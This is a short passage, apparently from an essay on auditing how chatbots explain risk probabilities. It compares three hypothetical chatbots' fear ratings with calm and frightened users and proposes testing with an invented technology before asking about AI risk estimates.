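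| Chatbot | 0.2%, calm user | 20%, calm user | 0.2%, frightened user | 20%, frightened user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Chatbot A passes. Chatbot B's explanations are equally frightening at both probabilities. Chatbot C does well until a frightened user asks about the smaller risk, so an audit with only calm users would miss the problem. Auditors would again need some readers who see only the plain figures.

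Real AI risk is an awkward subject for the audit because a chatbot briefed with only the 0.12% estimate might add that other experts say 20%. An honest communicator should add this, but it would make the comparison less clear. Auditors could begin with an invented technology that could kill everyone but has no published risk estimates. They could then ask about AI and check separately whether the chatbot includes both ends of the range.
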